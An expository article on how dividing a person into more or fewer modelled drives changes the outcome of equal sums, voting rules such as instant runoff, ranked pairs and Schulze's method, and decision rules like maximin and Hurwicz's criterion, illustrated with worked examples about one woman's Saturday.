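# How splitting or merging a person's drives changes the result of aggregating them

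## Drives, aggregation rules and four ways to change the division

People often want several things that they cannot all have, and writers in psychology, economics and philosophy have long described this by treating one person as several. They divide the person into drives, each with its own preferences, and some procedure turns those preferences into a single choice. Freud's id, ego and super-ego are an early version. Economists have mostly used two selves, such as a far-sighted planner and an impulsive doer. Social choice theory, bargaining theory and the philosophy of moral uncertainty supply procedures for combining the preferences. But nothing determines how finely to divide the person, and under many of these procedures the choice changes when one drive is listed as two, or two are listed as one.

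A *drive* is one of a person's motives, modelled as an agent with its own preferences. Many authors call it a "subagent" or "sub-self". The *utility* of an option for a drive is a number that measures how well the option satisfies that drive. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that takes the preferences of all the drives and returns one choice or a ranking of the options. *Granularity* is how finely the modeller has divided the person. Treating a drive as an agent assumes only that the motive, taken alone, would favour some options over others.

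Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025), in *Allocation among multiple selves*, give a compact example of the whole apparatus. Their consumer chooses between an ordinary good and a temptation such as chocolate. Two sub-selves, Cold and Hot, both like both goods, but Hot would give up more of the ordinary good for a little more of the temptation. A third part, Ego, has no taste for either good. It divides the budget between the other two so as to maximise a weighted average of their utilities,

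U(Ego) = γ · U(Cold) + (1 − γ) · U(Hot),

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium of this game Cold buys only the ordinary good and Hot buys only the temptation, so each spends more lopsidedly than it would with the whole budget in hand. In the worked case, Cold alone would put 40% of the money into the temptation and Hot alone would put in 70%; Ego settles somewhere between.

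The model uses a weighted average to aggregate two sub-selves, each with its own tastes, and takes their number as given. Suppose γ is one half and a colleague describes Cold as two drives, prudence about money and prudence about health, which have the same utilities. If the colleague then weights all three drives equally, Cold's total weight rises from one half to two thirds without any new information about the consumer.

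This matters to anyone who acts on another person's behalf, whether a guardian, a friend booking a holiday or a piece of software, because a result that depends on how the person's drives are divided is a poor guide to what that person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose users' preferences shift over time, gives a related warning that anyone who collapses a person's several layers of preference into one objective will favour whichever signals are easiest to observe.

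### Nadia's Saturday

Nadia has a free Saturday and can work, see friends or stay in. Three of her drives affect her choice, and the table gives the utility of each option for each drive.

| Drive | Work | Friends | Stay in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Company | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Rest | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Equal sum | 11 | 17 | 13 |

The simplest aggregation rule adds the utilities in each column, giving every drive the same weight, and picks the option with the largest total. Averaging picks the same option, since it divides every total by the number of drives. The rule assumes that a point of Achievement is worth as much as a point of Rest, and the example relies on this substantial assumption without justifying it. Friends wins with 17. It ranks first only for Company, but it ranks second for both other drives and has a fairly high utility for Rest.

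If the modeller lists Achievement twice, the totals become 21, 19 and 13, and Nadia goes to work. Friends had led Work by 6 points, but Achievement favours Work over Friends by 8, so the second copy puts Work ahead by 2. If the modeller lists Rest twice instead, the totals are 12, 22 and 23, and she stays in. Nadia's feelings are the same in every case, yet any of the three options can win depending on which drive, if any, the modeller lists twice.

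Duplicating every drive doubles the totals to 22, 34 and 26, so Friends still wins. The number of drives alone therefore doesn't change which option wins under a sum. The distortion comes from uneven division, where one part of the person gets more entries than another.

Less mechanical proposals have the same weakness. *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety* (moridinamael, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how a very capable AI might work out which of a person's subagents to serve and which to disregard. Its tentative first idea is to score each subagent by adding up how all the others would feel about it getting its way, and perhaps to ignore those with very low scores. On Nadia's table, let "getting its way" mean getting its favourite option, and let the other drives' utilities stand for their feelings. Achievement then scores 1 (0 from Company, 1 from Rest), Company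 scores 7 and Rest scores 3, so Achievement is the drive the AI would be most likely to ignore. Entering Achievement twice moves it from the lowest score to the highest, because each copy gets 10 points from the other. The scores become 11 for each copy of Achievement, 9 for Company and 3 for Rest.

### The four changes

Any aggregation rule has to handle four ways of redrawing the division. The table applies each to Nadia under the equal sum, listing utilities and totals in the order Work, Friends, Stay in.

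| Division | New entries | Totals | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three drives | none | 11, 17, 13 | Friends |
| Exact duplicate of Achievement | Achievement again (10, 2, 0) | 21, 19, 13 | Work |
| Near-duplicate of Achievement | Recognition (9, 2, 1) | 20, 19, 14 | Work |
| Component split of Achievement | Money (6, 0, 0) and Mastery (4, 2, 0) in its place | 11, 17, 13 | Friends |
| Merger of Company and Rest, adding | Leisure (1, 15, 13) in their place | 11, 17, 13 | Friends |
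| Merger of Company and Rest, averaging | Leisure (0.5, 7.5, 6.5) in their place | 10.5, 9.5, 6.5 | Work |

An *exact duplicate* is a second drive with the same preferences as one already on the list. Under an equal sum, entering a drive *m* times multiplies its weight by *m*. Work and Friends tie when Achievement has a weight of 1.75, so a second full copy is more than enough to change the result. Hardly anyone would write the same word twice. A more likely mistake is to list "achievement" and "success" separately and give them the same numbers.

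A *near-duplicate* is a drive whose preferences differ only slightly from those of one already listed. In the table, Recognition, Nadia's wish that her colleagues think well of her, is a near-duplicate of Achievement. Work serves it almost as well as it serves Achievement, and staying in also serves it slightly, because Nadia makes a better impression on Monday if she is rested. Work still wins, now by one point.

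However, the resemblance itself does not affect the sum. Any added drive sends Nadia to work if it favours Work over Friends by more than 6 points and Work over Stay in by more than 2. A fear of her manager's temper could do that, though it is nothing like a love of achievement. Near-duplicates are therefore harder to correct for than exact ones. Anyone who tries has to decide how similar two drives must be to need correcting, and whether the second deserves some weight of its own, which is disputed.

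A *component split* replaces a drive with parts that have different goals and whose utilities add up to the original's. Achievement might split into a wish for money (Money) and a wish to get good at something (Mastery). Work gives Nadia 6 points of Money and 4 of Mastery. An evening with friends, some of whom are in her trade, gives her 2 points of Mastery and no Money. The split doesn't change the equal sum, because the parts add up to the original score, as 6 + 4 = 10 does for work. This holds only if the parts keep their smaller numbers. If a modeller stretches Money back to a ten-point scale, the total for work changes.

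Under some other rules, the split changes the result. Suppose each drive casts one vote for its favourite option. With the original three drives, the vote is a three-way tie. After the split there are four drives, and Work wins because two of them, Money and Mastery, vote for it. Whether a division is harmless therefore depends on the rule used to aggregate the drives.

A *merger* replaces several drives with one. A modeller who merges Company and Rest into Leisure must also assign utilities to Leisure, and the table shows two ways to do so. Adding the old utilities reverses a component split and leaves the totals unchanged. Averaging them halves the weight of both drives while Achievement keeps its full weight, so Nadia goes to work. A modeller may still be tempted to average, because it keeps Leisure on the same ten-point scale as the other drives, whereas a utility of 15 looks like a data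 error.

### How many drives there are

Psychologists do not agree on a list of human motives. If they did, a modeller could adopt it and avoid most of these problems. Maslow listed five kinds of need, McDougall thirteen instincts, and Murray forty-four variables of personality. Reiss's sixteen basic desires include nothing called achievement, so a modeller using his list would probably have to spread Nadia's Achievement over power, status and perhaps saving. Schwartz first divided human values into ten and later into nineteen. The newer list splits power into dominance and resources but keeps achievement whole. A modeller who switched from the older list to the newer one and still gave every entry the same weight would double the weight of power relative to achievement.

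Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021) write in *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* that no consensus has emerged on which motives exist or how many there are. They had derived fifteen from evolutionary theory, and a factor analysis of answers from 500 people in the UK recovered all of them except comfort.

*Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (Talevich, Read and colleagues, 2017) is the most thorough attempt to build a list of motives from the ground up, and it makes the choice of granularity explicit. The researchers started with 135 motives that members of the same research group had earlier drawn from the literature, then added others, many of them things people try to avoid, for a total of 161. They asked people in the United States to sort the motives on a screen into groups of similar ones. The task took about 45 minutes, and 489 people aged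 18 to 70 finished it. The researchers counted how often people had put each pair of motives in the same group and fed the counts into Ward's method, a clustering procedure that joins items step by step into larger groups while keeping the variation within each group as small as possible.

The output is a tree with three top-level branches, called Meaning, Communion and Agency. Lower down, the tree divides into 9, 14, 25 or 44 clusters, depending on the level. Agency corresponds roughly to Nadia's Achievement. At the nine-cluster level, Agency splits into Mastery & Competence and Financial & Occupational Success, which are close to her Mastery and Money.

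The tree divides unevenly, which distorts an equal sum. Religion & Spirituality is a single cluster at every level from nine to forty-four, while Agency has two clusters at the level of nine, three at fourteen, six at twenty-five and eleven at forty-four. If every cluster gets equal weight, the worldly ambitions in Agency count two, three, six or eleven times as much as a person's religion, depending on which level the modeller chooses.

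The researchers made the cuts by judgement. Three of them settled the forty-four most concrete clusters after what they describe as a fair amount of discussion and debate. For the levels in between, they drew lines across the diagram at even intervals and tried different numbers of lines until the divisions looked coherent. This is acceptable for their purposes, since they want a tool that lets a researcher choose a finer or broader level to suit the study. Success in prediction doesn't clearly favour one level either. In earlier work with the group's first list of motives, smaller and larger sets of motives predicted older adults' retirement plans about equally well, although Talevich and colleagues expect, by analogy with research on personality traits, that concrete levels will generally predict better than abstract ones.

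A taxonomy of this kind is also of limited use to a modeller. The instructions asked people to set their own values aside and sort by theme, so the tree shows which motives are similar in meaning, but not how strongly anyone holds them or whether they favour the same action on a given day. For example, "to do things quickly" and "to get things right" are in the same one of the forty-four clusters, but many people with a deadline would not think of them as one drive.

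Asking the person directly does not solve the problem, because a self-report is likely to contain near-duplicates. Talevich and colleagues note that people who write down their own motives tend to rephrase one to fill the space, or to list steps towards a single aim as separate aims.

The remaining option is to watch what the person does, but a result in Ambrus and Rozen's *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (2015) makes this look unpromising too. Even researchers who know exactly which rule combines the selves typically cannot test whether the model is true of somebody unless they limit the number of selves beforehand. Without a limit, some larger collection of selves will usually account for whatever the person did. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves from some other source.

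## What independence of clones protects against, and what it does not

In voting theory, the result of an election can depend on how many similar candidates stand. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, set out a test for rules that avoid this. A modeller who suspects that a list of drives contains duplicates usually can't rely on such a rule to correct for them, because it deals with duplicates among the options, and drives are usually treated as voters.

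### Clones on the ballot

Tideman calls a group of candidates *clones* if no voter ranks an outside candidate between two members of the group or level with any of them. The group must have at least two members and must leave at least one candidate out. Voters may disagree about the order within it. A rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone from the ballot never changes

1. whether some member of the clone group wins, or
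2. whether any given candidate outside the group wins.

The removal may change which clone wins.

When Tideman was twelve, he benefited from a rule without this property. He was running for class treasurer against a girl called Michelle, and he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. The class used *plurality*, under which each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Michelle's supporters all ranked Charlotte second and Charlotte's all ranked Michelle second, then the two girls were clones, and Michelle would have won by 23 votes to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

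A clone can thus hurt its own side under plurality, but it can help its side under the *Borda count*, which scores each candidate by counting how many candidates each voter ranks below it and adding up those counts. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) gives an example in which two voters prefer x to y and three prefer y to x, so y wins by 3 points to 2. If a copy of x is added and every voter ranks it directly below x, x gains a point on all five ballots and rises to 7. Since y gains points only from the three voters who already preferred it, it reaches 6, and x wins even though only a minority prefers it to y.

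Nadia's Saturday shows the same effect. Achievement ranks her options Work, Friends, Stay in; Company ranks them Friends, Stay in, Work; and Rest ranks them Stay in, Friends, Work. The Borda scores are 4 for Friends, 3 for Stay in and 2 for Work. If we add the option of staying in with a film, which every drive ranks just below Stay in, then Friends and Stay in tie on 6. Adding a third version of staying in, ranked just below the second, puts Stay in ahead of Friends by 9 to 8.

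### Three rules that pass

Suppose fifteen colleagues are choosing an outing.

| Colleagues | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Restaurant | Cinema | Bowling |
| 5 | Cinema | Bowling | Restaurant |
| 4 | Bowling | Restaurant | Cinema |

The restaurant wins under plurality, with six votes. Then somebody replaces "restaurant" with two entries, Luigi's and Marco's, which all the colleagues place next to each other in their rankings. Of the six who most wanted a restaurant, four prefer Marco's. Of the other nine, six prefer Luigi's. The cinema now has five first-choice votes, Marco's and bowling have four each, and Luigi's has two, so the cinema wins under plurality.

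*Instant-runoff voting*, which Tideman calls the alternative vote, removes the candidate with the fewest first choices, passes those votes to each voter's next remaining choice, and repeats until one has a majority. With one restaurant on the ballot, bowling is eliminated first and the restaurant beats the cinema by 10 to 5. With two, Luigi's is eliminated first and both its votes pass to Marco's. Marco's then has the six votes that the single restaurant started with, and the rest of the count is the same.

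The reasoning covers any number of clones. When a clone drops out while others remain, its votes go to the remaining clones and no outsider's total changes. An outsider who drops out while several clones remain has no more votes than any one of them, and so fewer than the group would have had as a single candidate. Once only one clone is left, it has the same votes and faces the same rivals as if it had been the only clone from the start.

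Removing candidates in rounds does not by itself make a rule independent of clones. The Coombs rule removes the candidate with the most last places in each round. In one of Tideman's examples, with 48 voters, a candidate wins under this rule when its clone is on the ballot and takes nine of the last places, but is eliminated first when the clone is absent. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that, among runoff rules that score the candidates in each round, only the single transferable vote (called instant runoff when there is one winner) satisfies an independence-of-clones property.

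Tideman examined thirteen existing voting rules, and only two were independent of clones. One produced a tie whenever the leading candidates beat one another in a circle. Under the other, instant runoff, a candidate who beats every rival head to head (a *Condorcet winner*) can still lose, and a candidate can lose because some voters ranked that candidate higher. Tideman therefore designed a new rule.

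His *ranked pairs* rule uses the margin of each head-to-head contest, which is the number of voters on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. The rule goes through the contests from the largest margin to the smallest and fixes each result in the final ranking, unless that result contradicts those already fixed. Among the colleagues, the cinema beats bowling by 7, the restaurant beats the cinema by 5, and bowling beats the restaurant by 3. The first two results rank the restaurant first, the cinema second and bowling third. The third result contradicts this ranking, so the rule skips it and the restaurant wins.

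Clones have the same margin against any outsider, because no voter ranks an outsider between them. Luigi's and Marco's, for example, each beat the cinema by 5 and lose to bowling by 3. Tideman's proof supposes that some outsiders end up between two clones in the final ranking. One of these outsiders has the largest margin for or against the clones. If the clones beat it, moving the lower clone up next to the upper one respects that margin and overrides only smaller ones, if any. If it beats the clones, moving the upper clone down next to the lower one does the same. Either way a better ranking exists, so the rule would not have chosen the original one. The clones therefore stay together, and deleting one leaves the order of everything else unchanged.

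The argument requires the margins to differ. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, give an example in which ties make the rule violate independence of clones. It has nine voters and seven candidates, two of them clones, with ten contests tied at a margin of 3. With both clones present, candidate *a* can win if the rule takes the tied contests in a suitable order. With one clone removed, *a* cannot win under any order. Zavist and Tideman fix this by using one voter's ranking to break all ties. The rule orders tied contests by their higher-ranked candidates on that voter's ballot, and then by their lower-ranked candidates. An outsider could then come between two clones only if it tied with both and that voter ranked it between them, which the definition of clones rules out.

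Ties between margins rarely matter in a national election. But with three drives that each give a strict ranking, every margin is 1 or 3, so a tie-breaking procedure will often affect the result.

*Schulze's method* also uses margins, but it compares paths of victories. A path from one candidate to another is a sequence in which each candidate beats the next, and its strength is the smallest margin along it. A candidate wins if its strongest path to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest path back. The restaurant's path to bowling, through the cinema, has strength 5, and bowling's direct path back has strength 3. The restaurant also beats the cinema by 5, and the cinema's path back, through bowling, has strength 3. So the restaurant wins here too.

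*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) presents the method as a slight modification of minimax, an older rule that picks the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest. Tideman showed that minimax is independent of clones when they come in pairs but not when they come in threes. In his example, three clones each beat an outsider by 3 votes but beat one another in a circle by 9, 13 and 5. The outsider wins under minimax because its worst defeat is the smallest, even though it loses to every clone. Under Schulze's method the outsider cannot win, because each clone has a path to it and it has no path back.

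Paths also explain why extra clones do no harm. A path that runs through several clones can skip from the first clone to whatever follows the last, because all the clones have the same margins against outsiders. The shorter path has the same margins into and out of the group and only drops links in between, so it is never weaker. The contests among the clones therefore cannot affect whether the group beats an outsider. Zavist and Tideman use a replacement of this kind in their proof for ranked pairs.

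### Which clone should win

Independence of clones does not specify which member of a winning group of clones should win. *Composition consistency*, a stricter condition, settles this by requiring the rule to choose the same winner from the full ballot as it would in two stages. The first stage applies the rule with each group of clones treated as a single candidate. If a group wins, the second stage applies the rule to its members alone.

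Instant runoff fails because it sends the colleagues to Marco's, even though eight of the fifteen prefer Luigi's and it would win if only those two were on the ballot. Luigi's lost because the rule eliminated it when most of its supporters were still voting for the cinema or bowling. Ranked pairs chooses Luigi's because Luigi's one-vote win over Marco's doesn't contradict any result already locked in. The basic form of Schulze's method returns a tie because each restaurant has a path of strength 3 to the other through the cinema and bowling, and these paths are stronger than the direct margin of 1. Schulze claims composition consistency for a version of the method with a tie-breaking procedure.

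Tideman considered a two-stage rule that would search the ballots for clones, hold a contest within each group of clones, and then apply any voting rule to the survivors. He rejected it as incoherent. If a few voters rank an outsider between two clones, the first stage no longer applies to them, and the result can change abruptly although hardly any votes have changed. A modeller who plans to delete duplicate drives before counting faces much the same difficulty, because a tiny difference between two drives decides whether one is deleted.

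### Near-clones

Large elections rarely contain exact clones, because at least one voter usually ranks another candidate between the two. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) examines how much of the guarantee still holds when two candidates are almost clones. It measures closeness in two ways. The deletion measure, α, is the share of voters who do not rank the two candidates next to each other. The swap measure, β, is the average number of candidates that voters rank between the two. Both are zero for exact clones.

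The measures can give very different values. In an election with a hundred candidates and ten voters, suppose nine voters rank two candidates next to each other and the tenth ranks one first and the other last. The deletion measure is 0.1, but the swap measure is 9.8 because 98 candidates separate the two on the tenth ballot.

A natural requirement is that removing one of two near-clones should not change the result, except that the other should win if the removed one had been winning. No rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates can satisfy this, however close the near-clones are. Delemazure's proof needs only three candidates. Suppose 50 voters rank them a, b, c, another 50 rank them c, b, a, and one ranks them a, c, b. Only the last voter ranks another candidate between a and b, and no voter ranks one between b and c. If a wins, then b should win when a withdraws, but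 c beats b by 51 to 50. If b or c wins, then the other of those two should win when the winner withdraws, but a beats each of them by 51 to 50.

This is a strict test, and Delemazure also tries a weaker one, which requires only that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all fail even this test, however close the two are to being exact clones. His example for instant runoff has 405 voters, of whom only four rank another candidate between a and b.

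| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | a, b, c, d |
| 100 | b, a, c, d |
| 100 | d, a, b, c |
| 101 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

When a, b, c and d all run, d is eliminated first, its votes go to a, and a wins. If b is removed, two of b's votes go to d instead of a. This puts d just ahead of c, so c is eliminated first, c's 101 votes go to d, and d beats a by 203 to 202. If a is removed instead, d beats b by the same margin.

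The weaker test is easier to pass with only three candidates. If the rule gives a single winner, ranked pairs and Schulze's method always pass, and instant runoff passes as long as no more than a third of the voters rank the third candidate between the pair.

Delemazure then looked at real rankings from 1,070 local elections in Scotland, 48 figure-skating competitions with seven to nine judges each, and 2,581 juries. In each jury, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise their views. No Scottish election contained exact clones. The deletion measure of the closest pair in each election averaged 0.24, and 99.4% of the pairs at 0.2 or below came from the same party. Exact clones appeared in 46% of the skating competitions and 36.5% of the juries. When five voters rank four options at random, exact clones appear only 17.3% of the time.

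The table gives the share of near-clone pairs (deletion measure above 0 and up to 0.2) for which each rule met the stricter demand.

| Rankings | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish elections | 94% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| Juries | 85% | 83% | 71% | 73% |
| Skating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The skating figures are weak evidence about the rules, because those competitions usually had a clear winner whom almost any rule would pick. The other two rows suggest that protection against exact clones mostly carries over to near-clones. The juries are closest in size to a person with a handful of drives, and there the better rules still failed for about one near-clone pair in six. All four rules passed the weaker test for at least 90% of all pairs, near-clones or not, but Delemazure doubts that this means much. A pair of very different candidates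 often passes because one of them had no chance of winning, so removing it changes nothing.

Plurality also protects against one kind of clone. Goto considers a copy that every voter ranks directly below the original, such as the same restaurant at a higher price. Adding it changes nobody's first choice, so the plurality result stays the same. Goto proves that plurality is the only rule that keeps the winners the same after such an addition and also meets three standard conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and, whenever two separate groups of voters share some winners, select exactly those shared winners for the combined group.

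The result depends mostly on this restriction. Charlotte did not meet it, because her 11 supporters ranked her above Michelle. Goto also considers the case where a fixed share of the voters, neither all nor none, place the copy below the original. In that case, if there can be four or more options, no rule that awards points by position always preserves the choice among the original options, except one that declares everything tied.

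### Copied options and copied drives

All these results concern adding or removing an option while the voters stay the same. A modeller who lists Achievement twice instead adds a voter and leaves Nadia's three options unchanged.

With the original three drives, Friends beats Work by 2 to 1 and Stay in by 2 to 1, so ranked pairs and Schulze's method choose Friends. Instant runoff begins with a three-way tie for last place. Friends wins if Work or Stay in is eliminated first, but Stay in wins if Friends is eliminated first. Under Delemazure's convention, we follow every way of breaking the tie and report all the winners, which are Friends and Stay in.

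If the modeller lists Achievement three times, perhaps as "achievement", "success" and "getting ahead", Work is the first choice of three of Nadia's five drives and beats both Friends and Stay in by 3 to 2. Work therefore wins under instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's method. This does not violate independence of clones, because the set of options has not changed.

The next table applies the four changes of division to head-to-head contests among Nadia's options. Each score gives the first-named option's supporters first.

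| Division | Work v Friends | Work v Stay in | Friends v Stay in | Ranked pairs and Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three drives | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–1 | Friends |
| One exact duplicate of Achievement | 2–2 | 2–2 | 3–1 | Work and Friends tie |
| Two exact duplicates of Achievement | 3–2 | 3–2 | 4–1 | Work |
| Near-duplicate (Recognition) | 2–2 | 2–2 | 3–1 | Work and Friends tie |
| Component split (Money, Mastery) | 2–2 | 2–2 | 2–1 | Work and Friends tie |
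| Merger of Company and Rest | 1–1 | 1–1 | 2–0 | Work and Friends tie |

Rankings discard the sizes of the utilities, which changes the effect of some divisions. Recognition's utilities differ slightly from Achievement's, but it ranks the options in the same order, so it is an exact duplicate under these rules. The component split was harmless under the equal sum, but now Friends no longer wins outright, because Money and Mastery each count as a full vote for Work however small their utilities are. (The contest between Friends and Stay in has only three votes because Money is indifferent between them.) Merging Company and Rest also produces a tie, whether the modeller adds or averages their utilities.

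Breaking the ties as Zavist and Tideman propose doesn't remove the effect. When Achievement is listed once, Friends is certain to win. Suppose the modeller lists Achievement twice and picks one of the four drives at random to break ties. Half the time the pick is a copy of Achievement, and Nadia goes to work. The other half it is Company or Rest, and she sees her friends.

Tideman observes that every rule he examined treats all voters alike and gives the same result if every ballot is repeated the same number of times, so the outcome depends only on the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. Listing Achievement three times raises its share of the voters from a third to three fifths.

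The equal sum handles copied options but not copied drives. If a modeller adds a copy of an option, with the same utility for every drive, the table gains a column and no other total changes. But one extra row for Achievement changed the sum's choice. Voting theorists study protection against extra voters as a separate property called false-name-proofness. Another approach is to give similar drives less weight.

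Independence of clones is still worth having for the options, because it stops a modeller from changing the result for Nadia's Saturday by listing five ways of staying in. It may also apply more often than the word "clones" suggests. Friends and Stay in are clones by Tideman's definition, since each of her drives puts Work either first or last. Zavist and Tideman concede that candidates with little in common can satisfy the definition by chance, when no voter happens to have the preferences that would separate them. This is common with three voters and three options. If the rankings were random, some pair would be clones seven times in nine. The three-way tie in Nadia's plurality vote is a case of vote splitting, since Friends would beat Work by 2 to 1 if Stay in were not available.

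### When the drives are the candidates

Sometimes the question is which drive to serve. Suppose nine people who know Nadia each rank her drives by how much they deserve the Saturday. Five put Company first and four put Achievement first. The drives are the options and the nine people are the voters, so independence of clones applies directly. If Company is listed as two drives, "company" and "friendship", and its five supporters split 3 to 2 between them, Achievement wins under plurality with four votes. Instant runoff eliminates "friendship" and transfers its two votes to "company", which then wins 5 to 4, as Company did before the split.

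It doesn't matter whether Company or Friendship wins as long as both drives want the same thing. If Company wants a party and Friendship wants a quiet dinner with one person, the choice matters, and a rule can be independent of clones and still pick the one that most of the nine like less.

The case is harder when the drives vote on one another, much as in the LessWrong proposal for scoring subagents, because each extra drive adds both a candidate and a voter. In this example, each of Nadia's drives ranks all three by how well their favourite options suit it. Achievement ranks itself first, then Company, then Rest. Company ranks itself first, then Rest, then Achievement. Rest ranks itself first, then Company, then Achievement. Company beats each of the others by 2 to 1, so it wins under ranked pairs.

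The next table separates the two effects of listing Achievement under three names, which every drive ranks side by side.

| Names on the ballot for Achievement | Votes for Achievement | Served under ranked pairs | Score against the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Company | 2–1 |
| 3 | 1 | Company | 2–1 |
| 1 | 3 | Achievement | 3–2 |
| 3 | 3 | One of the three Achievement entries | 3–2 |

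The extra votes, not the extra names, change the result. Under plurality, each of the five entries votes for itself, so they tie with one vote each, as the three drives did before. If the tie is broken by drawing lots among the entries, Achievement's chance of getting the day rises from one in three to three in five, even though the effects of the extra names and extra votes seem to cancel in the count.

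## Rules that ignore how many drives agree

Instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all send Nadia to work once Achievement is on her list three times, because each copy adds a vote. To keep copies from ever mattering, the modeller must either correct the weights or use a rule that doesn't count drives. Mathematicians and economists described rules of the second kind in the early 1950s, while studying how to choose when nobody knows how likely each possible state of the world is.

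### States of the world as drives

A person deciding whether to carry a coat, with no idea how likely rain is, can still list the utility of each option if it rains and if it stays dry. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared the main rules for such decisions by the conditions they satisfy. One condition, *column duplication*, requires the ranking of the options to stay the same after adding a state with the same utilities as an existing one. For example, splitting "rain" into "rain on an odd date" and "rain on an even date" should not raise the coat's ranking.

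*Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) applies several results of this kind to groups of people by treating each state as an individual. If the individuals are drives, a rule that satisfies column duplication is *duplicate-proof*, meaning that its result stays the same however many exact duplicates of a drive the modeller lists. But a person facing unknown weather measures utility on the same scale in every state, while drives share a scale only if the modeller puts them on one, as Nadia's table does.

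Four rules dominate this literature.

- *Laplace's rule* is the equal average, which always picks the same option as the equal sum.
- *Maximin*, which Abraham Wald proposed, looks at the lowest utility that each option has for any drive and picks the option for which this is highest.
- *Hurwicz's rule* gives each option the score α × (highest utility) + (1 − α) × (lowest utility), where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and picks the highest score.
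- *Minimax regret*, from Leonard Savage, works out each drive's regret over an option, which is the gap between the most the drive could get from any available option and what it gets from this one. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example in which Laplace's rule fails. Restated in terms of drives, a party scores 8 on Company and 2 on Rest, and a walk alone scores 1 on Company and 7 on Rest. The party wins with an average of 5 against the walk's 4. If the modeller lists Rest twice, the party's average falls to 4 and the walk's rises to 5, so the walk wins.

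The other three rules pick the party whether Rest is counted once or twice. A second copy of Rest only repeats existing utilities, so the lowest and highest stay at 2 and 8 for the party and 1 and 7 for the walk. The copy also has the same regrets as the original, so the largest regret stays at 5 for the party and 7 for the walk.

### Why only the best and the worst count

Leonid Hurwicz found in 1951 that very few rules satisfy column duplication, and he and Kenneth Arrow later published a cleaner version of the result. Maskin states the theorem with four conditions.

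1. The rule puts the options in a consistent order, and the order of any two doesn't depend on which others are available.
2. An option that gives every drive at least as much as another ranks at least as high.
3. Relabelling the drives or the options changes nothing.
4. The rule is duplicate-proof.

A rule that meets all four can use only the highest and the lowest utility of each option.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a blog post, contains a short proof. Write an option's utilities for drives A, B and C as a list. B and C both get 0 from (10, 0, 0) and 10 from (0, 10, 10), so they are duplicates for this comparison and the modeller can delete one. That leaves (10, 0) and (0, 10), which must tie because they differ only in the labels of the drives. So (10, 0, 0) ties with (0, 10, 10). By relabelling, (10, 0, 0) also ties with (0, 0,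 10), so (0, 0, 10) ties with (0, 10, 10). Any option (0, x, 10), with x between 0 and 10, ranks between (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) by the second condition. Because those two tie, (0, x, 10) ties with both, so B's utility makes no difference.

The same steps work for a hundred drives. An option that fully satisfies one drive and does nothing for the rest ties with an option that fully satisfies ninety-nine and does nothing for one.

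Column duplication alone doesn't produce this result, because B and C are duplicates only on two options and may disagree about a third. The first condition carries the tie over to longer menus. Rules that don't satisfy it can ignore duplicates and still use the numbers in the middle. One such rule deletes duplicates and then averages. Suppose the modeller describes Rest as two drives, Sleep and Quiet, each of which gets 2 from the party and 7 from the walk. The rule deletes one of them, and the party wins by 5 to 4. Then a third option becomes available, a day in bed with the neighbours' radio on, which gives Company 0, Sleep 10 and Quiet 4. Sleep and Quiet now differ, so both count, and the averages are 4 for the party, 5 for the walk and about 4.7 for bed. Adding bed changes the winner from the party to the walk, even though bed isn't chosen.

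Minimax regret has the same weakness. Suppose Rest is a single drive again, and the day in bed scores 0 for Company and 10 for Rest. The party's largest regret rises from 5 to 8, the largest regret for the day in bed is also 8, and the walk wins with 7.

The four conditions leave open how to combine an option's best and worst utilities. Milnor showed that Hurwicz's rule is the only one left if we also require that an option better for every drive ranks higher, that the ranking is continuous in the utilities, and that rescaling all the drives' utilities together changes nothing. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) sets out a wider family of rules, which sort an option's utilities from lowest to highest and give each position a weight. Laplace's rule belongs to this family and weights every position equally. But with three or more drives, the only duplicate-proof rules in the family are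 those that put all the weight on the lowest and highest utilities.

To get maximin, Milnor replaced the condition about rescaling with one about compromise. If two options tie, an option that gives every drive the average of what they give must rank at least as high. The options (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) tie, and (0, 5, 5) is halfway between them, so cutting the best utility from 10 to 5 doesn't lower an option's rank. The modeller can repeat this step until the best utility is as close to 0 as desired, so the ranking depends only on the worst utility. Maskin derived maximin differently, for a modeller who trusts comparisons of level (Rest is worse off here than Company is there) but not the sizes of the differences. Maximin is then the only continuous rule that sometimes passes over the option with the highest best utility.

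One argument for Laplace's rule is Milnor's proof that it is the only rule that orders options consistently, treats drives symmetrically, favours options that are better for every drive, and ignores a drive's baseline, meaning that adding a constant to all of one drive's utilities changes nothing. Maximin doesn't ignore baselines. If Company gets 5 more from every option, the party's lowest utility is still 2, but the walk's rises to 6, so maximin switches to the walk. Minimax regret ignores both copies and baselines, which is possible only because its ranking depends on which options are available.

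### Dominance and leximin

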